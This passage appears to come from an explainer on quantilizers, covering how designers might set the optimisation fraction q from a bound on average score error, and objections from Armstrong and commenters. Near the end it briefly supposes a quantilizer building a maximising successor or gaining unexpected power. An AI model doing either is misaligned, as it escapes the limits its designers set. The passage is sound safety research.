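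Gillen's reply is that designers can set q from what they know about the scores. Suppose the scores are wrong by k on average across the base distribution. Treating the size of the error as the cost, Taylor's bound says that the average error in the quantilizer's choices is at most k/q. If S(q) is the average score in the top fraction, the average true value is therefore at least

S(q) − k/q.

Designers can choose the q that makes this as large as possible. In the example, ten scores in 1,000 are wrong by 12, so k = 0.12. The best q is about 0.47, which guarantees an average of 0.54. The designers don't need to know which actions are flawed, or even that the errors are concentrated in a few actions. As k falls towards zero, q does too, and the waste disappears. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski finds it appealing that greater certainty about the utility function allows more optimisation.

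Taylor had already proved a similar result. Gillen's version starts from a distribution over utility functions and a limit on how poorly that distribution predicts the true values of ordinary actions. The best policy is then often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoids the highest-scoring actions because their estimated values are too uncertain.

Armstrong's objection to worst-case rules applies here, because the designers could put their knowledge of the errors into the prior instead. If they suspected that every score above 1 was wrong, a maximiser would take the best sound action and achieve 1 instead of 0.54. But they would have to describe the errors that precisely, whereas Gillen's method needs only their average size. Gillen's method is a worst-case rule because it protects against the worst arrangement of errors of that size. A commenter made the same point more generally, arguing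 that the useful question is which errors a penalty guards against.

The method is still sensitive to k. If the designers check 100 of the 1,000 actions, they have about a 35 percent chance of seeing no flawed ones. They might then conclude that k is zero and let the agent maximise, which gives a value of −10. If they overestimate k tenfold, the rule gives q = 1 and the value is 0.40. Designers should therefore lean towards a high estimate. Gillen did this in his simulations, where the assumed limit was more than ten times the actual average error.

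A cautious q makes a quantilizer less useful when good actions are rare. If people find a good solution once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that imitates them needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and Taylor's bound then allows an expected loss a billion times that of imitating people directly. One commenter worried that developers would always be tempted to let an agent optimise a little more, and would notice only afterwards that they had gone too far. A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximises. Gillen's best guess at a remedy is to penalise policies that gain much more power than the designers expect.
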